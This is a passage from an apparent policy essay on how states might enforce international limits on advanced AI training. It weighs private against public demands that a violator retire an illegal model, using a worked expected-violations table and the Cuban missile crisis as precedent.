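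Mazarr, one of the RAND authors, proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he would also have the United States protect its AI industry by hiding, dispersing and strengthening parts of it. A target that had done the same would have less reason to fear later coercion if it complied. But inspectors would find it much harder to verify that a dispersed and partly hidden industry was keeping to an agreed limit.

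A reputation for restraint would make all these promises more credible. The survey experiment in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* suggests that a target considers whether the coercer kept an earlier deal. A state that expects to enforce AI limits therefore has reason to keep exactly to its promised terms in the first case, even if inspectors notice something else it wants changed.

### The case against discretion

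Other countries may need to see that a violation had consequences. If the coercer handles everything in secret, a third country might learn about the illegal model from its own spies but never hear that the target retired it. That country could conclude that major powers are free to ignore the limit. Kennedy probably wanted visible Soviet compliance over Cuba for a similar reason.

Whether to make the demand public depends partly on how many other countries might break the limit. Suppose the target would refuse a public demand 50% of the time and a private one 20% of the time. Suppose also that each other country has a 10% chance of breaking the limit if it sees a response to the violation and a 20% chance if it does not. The table shows the expected number of violations, including the target's if it refuses.

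| Other countries able to break the limit | Public demand | Private demand |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Three | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Five | 1.0 | 1.2 |

A private demand is better when few countries can train such models, and a public one is better when many can. The example favors public demands because it assumes that they affect other countries the same way whether or not the target complies. If the target openly refused and nothing happened to it, the others might be more tempted to break the limit than if they had never heard of the demand.

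Smaller countries would also have reason to distrust secret settlements. In the draft agreement, the United States and China can veto the technical body's decisions, see all its information and hold closed sessions. They could use these powers to overlook each other's violations while enforcing the limit on everyone else. A smaller country that suspected this would have less reason to obey. Other governments could also conclude from a secret settlement that pressure alone had worked, as they did after the secret deal over Cuba.

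The public may also have a claim to know if the model is dangerous. The draft lets the head of the technical body publish details when this could reduce the risk of human extinction. That seems right, but it means nobody can promise the target permanent secrecy.

A coercer could settle the matter privately and disclose part of it afterwards. The technical body could tell all the parties in confidence that it had investigated a violation and closed the case. Later it could publish the number of cases and their outcomes without naming anyone. Other countries would learn that violations have consequences, while the target would avoid complying publicly. But with only two or three countries able to train such models, people would probably guess which one it was.

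The coercer could also promise to keep the case private only if the target complied by a certain date. This would give the target a reason to act quickly, since delay would bring publicity as well as the original punishment. But the coercer can use this threat only once. After it has named the target, complying would be more humiliating and do more political damage at home, so a target that had already refused in private would be even less likely to give way.
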